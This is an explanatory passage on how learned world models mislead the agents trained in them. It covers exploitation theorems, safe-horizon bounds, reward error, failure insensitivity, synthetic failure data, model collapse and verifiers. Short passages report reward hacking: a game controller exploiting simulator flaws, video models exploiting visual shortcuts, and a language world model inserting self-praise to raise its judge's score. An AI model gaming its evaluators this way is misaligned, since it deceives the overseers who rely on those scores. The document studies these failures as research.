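The difference between those two slopes is statistically uncertain. The five observations also span only 125 milliseconds, less than one gait cycle, and may contain no information about the friction, in which case no model could respond to it. Schäfer and colleagues propose giving the model longer observations or the friction value itself, which would help distinguish these explanations. So far they have tested one task and one family of models.

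They regard their diagnosis as compatible with compounding error, and it is also partly compatible with the coverage account. But it changes the remedy, because recording more pushes on more surfaces will help only if the model receives information about the surface and uses it.

### How optimisation finds the errors

A world model's errors about rarely visited states may do no harm until an agent starts searching for high scores. In a constructed example, a robot compares 100 plans that are all really worth zero. The model's estimate for each plan is off by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 2.5 with 100 plans and about 3.9 with 10,000, all of it error. The estimates are right on average across all the plans, but the robot chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which favours plans whose value is overestimated.

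*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses "hallucinating value", a phrase from earlier research on Dyna, to describe high estimates for plans that would never succeed in reality. The errors in the example are independent, which is unlikely in a trained network. Similar situations often share an error, so policy training can move towards it in small steps, each of which raises the imagined score.

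Ha and Schmidhuber encountered model exploitation in 2018, in the game where the player dodges fireballs. In their first experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither tactic worked in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

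They responded by making the imagined game less predictable. To do this, they raised its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's predictions. The table shows average survival in time steps, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | In the world model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
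| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores. At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it scored well without any clever exploitation and had no chance to learn to dodge. Raising the temperature made any particular flaw harder to rely on, but eventually made the imagined game too difficult to teach the controller much. The imagined scores were highest where the real results were worst, so they couldn't have been used to choose the best temperature.

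### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, gives model exploitation a formal definition. Let *J(π)* be the expected return of policy *π* in reality and *Ĵ(π)* its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, *π* and *π′*, for which:

*J(π) > J(π′)* and *Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)*

Pushing the cup of water aside was worth about +0.46 in reality and −1.45 in the model. If going round the cup is worth 0.2 in both, pushing is the better policy in reality but the worse one in the model. This sense of exploitation is broader than the everyday one, because it includes errors like this, which make the robot too cautious without an optimiser having found a trick.

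The main result follows from how returns change under small adjustments to a policy, such as pushing slightly more often in one situation. The gradient is the direction of adjustment that raises the return fastest. If policies were laid out on a map, the model's return might rise fastest to the north and the real return fastest to the north-east. A short step west-north-west would then slightly raise the model's return but lower the real one. The policies at the two ends of that step form a reversed pair.

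Such a direction exists wherever the two gradients don't line up exactly. The paper proves that if they line up everywhere, all policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality. The proof relies on the return being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same return. The theorem therefore rules out a model that treats some unequal policies as equal but never puts any in the wrong order, unless it treats every policy as equal.

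Restricting the robot to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the result also covers the set of all policies within any fixed positive margin of the best. It also covers nearly deterministic policies. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, because such a list has no open subset. The paper offers no general guarantee for finite lists, but a designer can at least compare a few candidates directly in reality, and some methods certify such comparisons.

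The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will end up at the worse policy. In the map example, an optimiser following the model's gradient would walk north, which is also uphill in reality. The model's steepest direction lowers the real return only when it points more than 90 degrees away from the real gradient. A reversal may also be too small to matter. The proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a kitchen has continuous positions and speeds, some of which the robot can't observe.

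### The safe horizon

To set aside trivial reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance *ε*. (This is a different quantity from the one-step error above.) A model is *ε*-exploitable if some pair of policies is in the wrong order and the gap between their returns exceeds *ε* both in the model and in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper derives a safe horizon:

*H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2*

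The symbol *δ* is the model's largest one-step error over all states and actions. The error for each state and action is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. It ranges from 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. For example, suppose a push can only cause a spill or a slide. If the real chance of a spill is 10 per cent and the model predicts 4 per cent, the error for that push is 0.06.

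*H* is the longest effective horizon at which the formula rules out reversals larger than *ε*. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. With a tolerance of *ε* = 1, equal to the largest reward available in one step, and *δ* = 0.01:

*H = [ 2 + √( 0 + 4/0.01 ) ] / 2 = (2 + 20) / 2 = 11*

The discount factor can therefore be at most 1 − 1/11, or about 0.909. With *δ* = 0.06, *H* falls to about 5. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 333 steps. In a finite problem with that horizon and the same tolerance, *δ* would have to be below about 9 in a million.

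The scale of the rewards also matters. The kitchen rewards run from −10 to +1, a span of 11 points, so a tolerance of *ε* = 1 would permit reversals of up to 11 points, more than the penalty for spilling the coffee. To rule out reversals larger than one point, the designer has to set *ε* = 1/11. With *δ* = 0.01, the safe horizon is then about 3.6 steps and γ can be at most about 0.72, well below the 0.9 used for the robot.

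The formula is tight, so *δ* and *ε* alone cannot guarantee a longer horizon. The proof constructs a small world in which one of two actions risks losing all future reward, but the model assigns that risk to the other action. Most models won't be wrong in this way. In the paper's three-state examples, with γ = 0.9, the model with the larger worst-case error was safer. Its largest reversal was 0.66 with *δ* = 0.81, compared with 4.35 for a model with *δ* = 0.64. Exceeding the safe horizon removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean a harmful reversal will occur.

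The guarantee is hard to use because developers usually measure average error, which can be tiny while *δ* is large. Suppose a model covers 1,000 combinations of state and action, predicts 999 perfectly and gets one completely wrong. Its average distance is 0.001. Putting that figure into the formula with *ε* = 1 gives a safe horizon of about 33 steps, but the true *δ* is 1, so the safe horizon is 2 steps.

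Testing on held-out recordings may not reveal a combination of situation and action that the model predicts badly, since those recordings usually have the same gaps as the training data. If the error makes the action look better than it is, optimisation will tend to steer the policy towards it, and a combination that made up a thousandth of the test could then make up much of what the robot does.

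### Errors in the learned reward

A world model that predicts rewards can also be wrong about how good an outcome is. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) treats this reward error separately from error in the predicted states. In the paper's bound on the gap between real and imagined returns, the worst reward error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) because it can recur at every step. State error has a larger multiplier if the model, the reward or the policy is very sensitive to small changes. The bound held in all 525 test configurations but was typically dozens to hundreds of times larger than the actual gap.

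The reward was also much easier to learn in their synthetic test environment. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much data divided the average reward error by about 9 but the average state error by only about 1.3. The researchers used these averages as practical substitutes for the worst-case errors in the theory.

Random errors in the reward do limited damage to policy training. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a classic method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. If each observed reward is the true reward plus fresh random noise that averages zero, some rollouts look too good and others too bad, but the expected gradient doesn't change. The noise makes the gradient estimate more variable, but the upper limit on the added variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. A designer may therefore do better to buy many cheap, noisy reward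 labels than a few accurate ones.

A systematic error behaves differently. If the reward is too high whenever the plate is near the gripper, whether or not the robot has grasped it, then every rollout pushes the policy the same way. The expected squared error of the gradient is:

*V/K + ‖∇B‖²*

*V* is the variance of the estimate from a single rollout and *K* is the number of rollouts. *B* is the expected discounted sum of the reward errors over a rollout, and *∇B* is its gradient with respect to the policy. More rollouts shrink the first term but not the second. Errors do harm when some behaviour can increase them. An error that is the same everywhere does no harm in this fixed-length setting, because every policy accumulates the same amount of it.

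The result about noise therefore applies better to human labels or sensor readings than to a trained reward network. Once trained, the network normally gives the same wrong score each time it receives the same input, so its errors may average zero across all situations and still be systematic in each one. Both results also assume that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, so averaging does not correct for a world model that predicts the wrong states.

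*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) reports systematic reward error in practice. In this work, reinforcement learning trains the video world model itself, and a reward function scores each finished video. The researchers found rollouts whose high scores didn't reflect success at the task. They say such training can exploit visual shortcuts and generation artefacts while bypassing real physical interaction. The kitchen robot's world model, for example, could generate a video in which the plate appears in the gripper without the gripper closing on it.

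## How well world models predict failure

World models can miss failures, for example by predicting that a plate is in the gripper even when the gripper didn't close. One cause is that the training data contains few failures, because people record demonstrations to show a robot how a task should go and mostly keep the attempts that worked. Another is that failures often depend on small details of contact. A grip that is slightly too weak looks the same on camera as a firm one until the cup starts to slip.

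A model can also fit its training data perfectly while ignoring the action. Suppose the recordings show only gentle pushes on full cups and only hard pushes on empty ones. A predictor that looks at the cup and disregards the push can then match every recorded outcome. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for a simplified predictor. If the recorded action always depends on the situation alone, so that *a = π(x)*, then any predictor *f(x, a)* has a counterpart that never uses the action and fits the data equally well:

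*h(x) = f(x, π(x))*

Recordings of two different pushes on the same cup, one that slid it and one that tipped it, can test whether a predictor takes the push into account. A predictor that ignores the push must give both the same chance of success. Its combined logistic loss is lowest at 50 per cent, where it is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that gives the sliding push an 88 per cent chance of success and the tipping push 12 per cent has a combined loss of about 0.26.

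The proof shows only that training may permit a model to ignore actions, but one released model came close to doing so. Xu and colleagues edited the actions in 40 recorded episodes of a two-armed robot by freezing them, reversing their order or opening both grippers. All the reported changes in the model's predicted success were smaller than 0.01. Nobody ran the edited actions, but opening both grippers would probably prevent the robot from carrying anything.

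### Failure insensitivity

Xu and colleagues call a model failure-insensitive when its predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail in the same situation. This is not quite the same as optimism, because a model that predicts failure for every action is just as insensitive.

To measure how well world models predict failure, researchers took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, and altered them in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They then ran every altered sequence in the simulator. In the Goal group of tasks, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 succeeded despite the change.

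The model under test, Cosmos Policy, predicts the state that a sequence of actions leads to and gives that state a value, which is higher when success is likelier or nearer. A value above 0.5 counts as a predicted success. The researchers also report the average gap between the values of a successful sequence *a⁺* and a failed one *a⁻* from the same starting situation *x*:

*Δ = average of [ V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻) ]*

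A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the table, the arrow points from the released model to a repaired version.

| LIBERO group | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% → 30.2% | 30.5% → 38.0% | 0.497 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 65.7% → 47.7% | 36.6% → 35.0% | 0.518 → 0.629 |
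| Object | 54.6% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.464 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.7% → 99.4% | 0.479 → 0.493 |

The released model was close to guessing in all four groups. On Goal tasks, its average gap was 0.002. On LIBERO-10, it predicted failure for almost everything, so it gave hardly any false clearances. The discount factor may explain this, because LIBERO-10 tasks are long. At a discount of 0.99 per step, even a certain success is worth less than 0.5 when it is more than about 69 steps away.

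Some of the insensitivity may arise because the model predicts only 16 actions ahead, and a loose grip may not matter until later. Xu and colleagues list this among their limitations.

They also tested Ctrl-World, a video world model, on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They adapted the model to the scene using recordings of successful attempts, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real robot. In 65 cases, the predicted final images were closer to a recording of success than to the recording of the failure.

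### The repair and its price

The repair, CureWM, trains on the same kind of altered demonstrations. For LIBERO, it added 242 confirmed failures and 580 altered sequences that had succeeded, all from Goal tasks and from different demonstrations than the test sequences. It then trained the whole network further with its original objective. Training for the same number of steps on the official data alone left false clearances at 79.6 per cent.

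The 30.2 per cent in the table is the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9 per cent. Most of the test demonstrations were also in the official training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations outside that data. On those 53, the released model was already much less optimistic, at 26.4 per cent, and the repair lowered that figure to 11.3 per cent.

The official data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, so a lack of failures can't be the whole explanation. Repeating those failures more often during training left false clearances at 78.3 per cent. In a matched comparison, 140 new failures by the robot's own policy produced a value gap of 0.014, compared with 0.124 for 140 failures made by altering demonstrations. The new policy failures mainly lowered the model's values for good and bad actions alike. This fits the argument about paired actions,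 although the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

The repair worked poorly for some kinds of failure. When the gripper shook on contact, AUROC went from 0.52 to 0.51. For wrist tilt, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms nearly doubled, from 35.0 to 68.4 per cent.

On the real arm, the model predicted what looked like success for 27 of 30 failed sequences before repair and 10 of 30 after. The repaired model had trained on 145 recordings and the model it was compared with on 31, so the amount of data may account for part of the improvement. Three people judged a subset of the videos without knowing which model had made each one. A majority of them saw success in 8 of 15 failed sequences from the model before repair and in none from the repaired model.

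Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, and the repair could make those actions worse. In RoboCasa, a simulation of household tasks, 5,000 steps of training on altered grasps cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing a double door from 30 to 23. Longer training recovered most of the loss but roughly halved the value gap. The loss seems to have come partly from the network learning to imitate the failed actions. When the researchers removed that part of the training signal, success returned to 30 of 30 on the door but reached only 20 on the drawer. They also found no statistically established benefit from using the repaired values to choose among candidate actions, so better failure prediction has yet to produce better control.

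### When errors cancel

The released model would probably have satisfied anyone who checked its overall success rate on Goal tasks. To illustrate why, suppose the robot makes 100 pushes and the model predicts the result of each.

| | Cup slides | Cup tips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a slide | 49 | 21 false clearances | 70 |
| Model predicts a tip | 21 false alarms | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

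The predicted and real success rates are both 70 per cent. But the model caught only 9 of the 30 spills, which is what it would average by picking 30 pushes at random and predicting a spill for those. If the robot made only the pushes that the model approved, 21 of 70 would still tip the cup, the same 30 per cent as with no model at all. The overall rates reveal only the imbalance between the two errors:

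*predicted success rate − real success rate = (false clearances − false alarms) / trials*

Xu and colleagues' percentages imply almost the same pattern. On Goal tasks, the released model falsely cleared about 383 failures and raised about 365 false alarms. These errors nearly cancelled out, so it predicted success for 72 per cent of the sequences, close to the 71 per cent that succeeded. The repaired model made about 146 false clearances and 454 false alarms, which lowered its predicted success rate to 53 per cent. Judged by how closely the predicted rate matched the actual one, the repair made the model worse, even though it could tell successes from failures much more often. The exact totals depend on the 0.5 cut-off, which the researchers don't treat as a calibrated probability.

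### Which failures, and when

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a world model that matches reality on policies' success rates also matches it on the failures behind those rates. They ran each policy from corresponding starting conditions in a reference environment and in a world model, where the policy reacted to generated frames.

The main tests ran five policies 50 times each on each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The policies were π0.5, two versions of it trained on 50 and 20 per cent of its fine-tuning data, LingBot-VLA-v2 and FastWAM. Further tests used LIBERO and a real G1 humanoid that swept up rubbish and collected clothes.

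Two experts labelled every failure by type and by the stage at which it became decisive. In a planning failure, the robot chose the wrong object or order, while in an execution failure it chose correctly but failed to carry out the plan, for example by dropping the object. The table shows the RoboTwin results for all seven world models. The first row compares two runs of the simulator to show how much the results vary by chance.

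| Tested against the simulator | Success-rate correlation | Failure-stage correlation | Average error in failure-type rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator again | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 points |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 points |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 points |
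| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 points |

DW05 tracked success rates best, but it gave almost no information about the stages at which different policies fail. Dropping a block and misplacing it both count as failures, so a model can predict the right number of failures but at the wrong stages. In a task where the robot has to arrange blocks by size, the FastWAM policy failed in the simulator while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing a block in 16 per cent. DreamDojo predicted 6 and 46 per cent. A developer relying on DreamDojo would work on placement when the main problem was the grasp. BWM matched the 66 per cent exactly, though its correlation for failure stages across all tasks was only 0.045.

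The contrast between success rates and failure stages depends mainly on DW05, because the other six models didn't track success rates well. Each correlation covers only five policies, although the researchers average over tasks. The figures are far below the 0.983 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, but here the policies had to react to generated frames, so an early error could change everything the robot did afterwards.

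Zhang and colleagues also looked for the point at which a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar RoboTwin scenes between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the simulator's rates again with new random seeds. The world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. Choosing pairs with large differences left more room to understate than to overstate, but the errors were often severe. When a bottle was turned a further 20 degrees, one policy's measured success rate fell from 100 per cent to 0. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of 20 points.

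### When an agent judges its own plan

*Train An Imaginative Agent* records similar mistakes by a model that judges its own plans. In a three-box Sokoban puzzle, the model wrote "this plan succeeds; all boxes reach their targets in 9 moves," but the plan failed when the agent carried it out. In a Pacman game, the ghost caught the player on the seventeenth move, but the model had imagined seven more moves after that.

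Aggregate figures show that errors like the one in the Sokoban case were common. Before reinforcement learning, the model often compared two plans. On three-box puzzles with hidden dead ends, it judged the first plan a failure in 31.7 per cent of these comparisons, but 61.0 per cent of the first plans failed when the researchers executed them. The model therefore wrongly cleared the first plan in at least 29 per cent of comparisons, and in more if any of the plans it rejected would have worked.

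After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model drew up a second plan only when it expected the first to fail, and between 95.5 and 100 per cent of those rejected plans did fail. Its predictions of success were still poor evidence that a plan would work. Across four sets of puzzles, it stopped after one plan in 277 of 400 episodes, and the agent failed 236 of the 400. Even if all 123 episodes with a second plan failed, at least 113 of the 277 accepted plans must have failed too.

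Inaccurate imagined frames may not be the main cause in Sokoban. In a separate test on four-box puzzles, replacing them with correct frames raised the success rate only from 40 to 43 per cent. In Pacman, the same replacement raised it from 37 to 81 per cent.

### Failures made by a world model

Real failures are slow to collect. Xu and colleagues ran 8,000 simulated episodes with a good policy and got 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. Some researchers therefore use world models to generate failures as training data, even though these models tend to predict success.

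Dream2Fix, which Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, introduce, works as follows:

1. It takes a successful real demonstration and finds the moment when the gripper opens or closes.
2. It alters the actions around that moment. The gripper closes late, closes weakly or stays open, or the arm is slightly out of position.
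3. Ctrl-World generates a video of the altered actions.
4. Four filters check the video, and Dream2Fix keeps it only if it passes them all.
5. The program works out a correction from the change it made, such as "move two steps left".
6. A vision-language model trains on more than 120,000 of these pairs to diagnose failures and suggest corrections.

Four filters removed 41.9 per cent of the videos. One uses a vision-language model to compare each video with the original success and decide whether it shows a failure without serious visual defects. Another estimates the gripper's movement from the frames and compares it with the movement given to Ctrl-World as input. A third rejects movements that would exceed the arm's limits on joint angle, speed or acceleration. The fourth tracks points across the image to catch flicker and distortion.

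These filters check that the video looks like a failure and that the arm moves plausibly, but not whether the failure would really happen. If a slightly weak grip would have held the cup but Ctrl-World shows it slipping smoothly, the false alarm can pass all four filters. If the grip would have failed but the video shows it holding, the first filter should discard the video. The dataset will therefore tend to lack failures that the world model can't depict.

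The correction has a firmer basis, because undoing the alteration restores a movement that worked. The paper's main result is 81.3 per cent correction accuracy, compared with 19.7 per cent for GPT-4o, but the test videos were also synthetic. On 100 real recordings, the trained model scored 47.2 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 18.3 per cent for the base model without this training. Some of the improvement over the base model may come from learning the required answer format.

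When a real robot carried out the suggested corrections, it recovered from 46 per cent of failures with the Dream2Fix model and 36 per cent with Gemini. For failures by another policy, OpenVLA, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. Each setting had 50 runs, so each gap is about five recoveries and could be due to chance. The robot trials didn't include the untrained base model, so they don't measure how much the generated failures contributed.

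*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses recorded failures to generate video of possible new ones. It fine-tunes a Cosmos world model on recordings of successful and failed attempts, and vision-language models mark when each failure occurs. The program then pairs the failed segment with a successful recording at the same step of the task and inserts the failed movement into the successful one. The world model generates about three seconds of video from the successful recording's scene. For example, the movement that once dropped a reel outside a bin might now drop a different reel onto a table.

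The label is based on what the generated video shows rather than on what the donor did. In a factory task, 108 attempts yielded 75 usable failure clips, including six that showed a different failure from the intended one. Human reviewers checked that the videos were coherent, preserved the scene and showed the labelled event. Across all the factory experiments, filtering removed 9.8 per cent of the videos. The movement comes from a real failure in another place, but, as with Dream2Fix, nobody ran the new movement in the new scene to check that it would fail there.

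Santhosh and colleagues used the generated clips to train a failure detector and tested it on real recordings from a separate session. It found 33 of 36 failures and raised no alarms in 41 clean episodes. The better of two detectors trained only on real data found 28 failures and raised alarms in five clean episodes. The researchers corrected some test labels after inspecting false positives, so the alarm figures call for some caution. They report no test in which the detector helped a robot complete a task.

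A detector may benefit from these videos even if the physics is wrong, because it only has to recognise a reel on the floor, not identify the movement that would have put it there. A world model or planner needs the correct link between action and result. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of getting that link wrong by labelling all 822 altered demonstrations as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded in the simulator. The resulting model made false clearances on 57.9 per cent of new test failures, compared with 30.2 per cent for the model trained with the correct labels. On the failures used in training, it appeared to do better than the correctly trained model, with 10.3 per cent against 16.9, but it also gave the successful versions an average value of only 0.147.

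## What happens when models are retrained on their own imagined data

Xu and colleagues trained a model in a single round on demonstrations with wrong failure labels, which made its predictions worse. In a retraining loop, the error can grow because the model that learned from the wrong labels generates the next round of training data. Whether it grows depends on how much real data each round includes and which rollouts pass the approval step.

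### One error, three outcomes

In this constructed example, the kitchen robot's world model again gives the push an 80 per cent chance of tipping the cup, when the real chance is 10 per cent. In each round, the model imagines enough pushes for chance to average out, and a new version trains only on those pushes and learns their failure rate exactly. Real networks only approximate these conditions, so the figures are illustrative and do not predict real results.

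If every rollout goes into training, the new version sees 80 per cent failures and predicts 80 per cent, so the error persists. Now suppose a share *α* of each round's data comes from real pushes chosen at random. The next estimate is:

*q_next = α × 0.1 + (1 − α) × q*

With *α* = 0.2 the error shrinks by a fifth each round, and after ten rounds the estimate is about 0.18.

The error grows when the filter on imagined data favours outcomes that match it. Suppose a judge has the same error about friction as the model, so it keeps 90 per cent of the imagined spills but only 30 per cent of the imagined slides. Each round of filtering then multiplies the odds of a spill by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Without real data, two rounds of retraining raise those odds from 4 to 12 to 36, and the estimated probability of a spill from 0.80 to 0.92 to 0.97.

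With both the judge and some real pushes, which skip the judge, the next estimate is:

*q_next = α × 0.1 + (1 − α) × 3q / (1 + 2q)*

| Real share of each round's data | Estimate settles near |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.15 |

The starting estimate doesn't affect where the loop ends. If a fifth of the data are real, a model that begins with the correct spill probability of 0.1 also climbs to 0.73, so correcting the original friction error wouldn't help for long. Pushing the cup of water is worthwhile if the chance of a spill is below about 0.27, but the estimate settles below that only when roughly 60 per cent or more of the data are real.

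Assuming that the robot makes real pushes at random is optimistic. A robot that predicts a spill doesn't push, so half of its experience may be real and still include no real pushes.

Many training pipelines do the opposite and favor keeping successes. Swapping the judge's two percentages gives estimates of 0.80, 0.57, 0.31, 0.13, and 0.05. After three rounds the model is nearly right, and a developer who checked it then would probably conclude that the filter works, but one round later it predicts half the real number of spills.

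### Model collapse

Researchers first studied this loop in models that generate text and images. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects, a problem known as model collapse. They were considering future language models that learn from a web full of earlier models' text.

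Collapse can happen even without a biased judge, because finite samples lose rare events by chance. Suppose one push in 100 snaps the cup's handle. Even if the model has that rate exactly right, a set of 100 rollouts has a 37 per cent chance of containing no snapped handle, and a model that learns its rates only from such a set will never generate one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a loop with no real data ends with a single outcome, and that cautious sampling settings such as a low temperature also remove rare events. The 80 per cent in the earlier example therefore persists only on average. With finite samples, the estimate would wander until it stuck at "always tips" or, in one loop out of five, "never tips". This matters for robots because the worst failures are often rare, and a model that has lost them will classify unsafe actions as safe.

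*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. Earlier experiments that found collapse had replaced the real data with synthetic data. The 2024 experiments sampled from the previous model without selecting among its outputs, and the paper leaves human filtering to future work.

With the spill-favouring judge, keeping old data slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. If the robot starts with 100 real pushes, ten of which spilled, and adds 100 approved rollouts each round while keeping all earlier data, its estimated spill probability rises from 0.10 to 0.55 after ten rounds. If each round's rollouts replace the earlier data, the estimate passes 0.999 over the same ten rounds.

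### What a verifier contributes

More recent work asks what happens when a check filters the generated data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a loop in which a model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model retrains on those that pass. Their theory covers linear regression, where the model estimates a list of coefficients *θ*. The verifier has its own estimate, *θ_c*, and accepts an example that lies close enough to what *θ_c* predicts. After *k* rounds, under a suitable retraining scheme:

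*average of ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × average of ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise*

Here *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks every round, and the noise vanishes as the number of samples grows. The true coefficients don't appear in the bound. The model converges to the coefficients built into the verifier, even if those are wrong, and a stricter verifier only speeds up the convergence.

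The early rounds can still improve the model, because filtering removes random error even as it adds the verifier's bias. If we apply this loosely to the cup, with a verifier whose estimate is 0.3, a model that starts at 0.8 will improve and then stall at 0.3, while one that starts at 0.15 will get worse.

Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image generator. It started from 500 real pictures of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the 10 per cent of its outputs that a separate network, the verifier, rated most realistic. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. But the strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 pictures, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, the generator's quality levelled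 off early or declined. In another test, a small language model improved at summarising news when a verifier filtered its summaries by comparing them with reference answers, but made no meaningful progress without a filter.

The lesson for agents is that a check helps only if it uses information about the world that the model lacks. The details of the theory may not apply to agents, because it keeps the inputs the same in every round, whereas an agent's policy keeps changing which actions' results the model has to predict.

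Agreement can be a poor substitute for outside information. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language agents that write their conclusions into a memory store and read them back. When a gate admitted entries for their consistency, the false share of the store rose to 99.3 per cent for every model, because the gate favoured a majority that was already false. A fixed number of verified facts helped more when supplied early than late. The experiments used mostly artificial facts and retrieved records at random; ranking the records by similarity changed the results a great deal. The paper makes no claim about retraining, which also changes the model's weights.

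A model can also learn to exploit the judge that scores its predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could teach its language world model to insert self-praise into predicted observations, which raised the judge's score without making the simulation more accurate. Part of the remedy was a rule-based check that marks some predictions right or wrong, regardless of any praise they contain.

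### DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which trains language agents in a simulated environment. A language model, called the experience model, receives the agent's action, reasons in text about its effect, and predicts the next state and whether the task has succeeded. When the agent succeeds at a task only some of the time, the experience model also generates harder variants of that task.

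The results table lists DreamGym as using zero real data, but that figure counts only interactions during reinforcement learning. The experience model had already learned from recorded attempts in the real environments: 3,600 for the shopping benchmark WebShop, 5,200 for the household game ALFWorld and 4,800 for the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. Recorded attempts also seed a replay buffer, which supplies similar examples to guide each prediction. Generated attempts are added to the same buffer, so a false prediction can become an example that guides later predictions. The buffer still helped on balance, since removing it cut WebShop success from 63.9 to 59.2 per cent.

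The table shows success rates on the benchmarks themselves for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, using the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

| Reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, across three agent models and two learning methods, agents trained only on DreamGym's imagined experience did worse than agents trained on 80,000 real steps in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 1 to 9 points. When 5,000 real steps were added to the imagined experience, the agents did better than those trained on 80,000 real steps in 9 of the 12. This suggests that imagined practice works best as preparation for a shorter period of real practice.

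The WebArena results are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives success rates above 30 per cent, but its table shows 9.1 to 14.5 per cent for DreamGym alone. The test has 165 tasks, so the difference between 6.1 and 9.1 per cent is five tasks. The real-environment baseline was also weak, because the researchers could run only four sessions at a time and some tasks received wrong scores.

The paper includes a guarantee that training in the simulation improves the agent in reality:

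*real gain ≥ imagined gain − penalty for changing the policy − 2 × [ ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)² ]*

*R_max* is the largest reward, *ε_R* is the largest reward error, and *ε_P* is the largest transition error, the same worst-case quantity as *δ* in the safe-horizon formula. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9, the reward model is perfect and *ε_P* = 0.03, the last term is 10.8. No policy can earn more than 10, so the guarantee is uninformative. The paper asserts that both errors can be very small in practice. In its direct check of the generated experience, GPT-4o graded 100 attempts for qualities such as consistency and factual errors.

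### Updating the policy and the world model together

DreamGym's buffer changes during training, but its experience model is trained on recorded data. Other systems retrain the world model as well. *WebEvolver* (2025) updates a web agent together with a world model, which generates training data for the agent and lets it look ahead before acting. The paper reports a 10 per cent gain over earlier self-improving agents.

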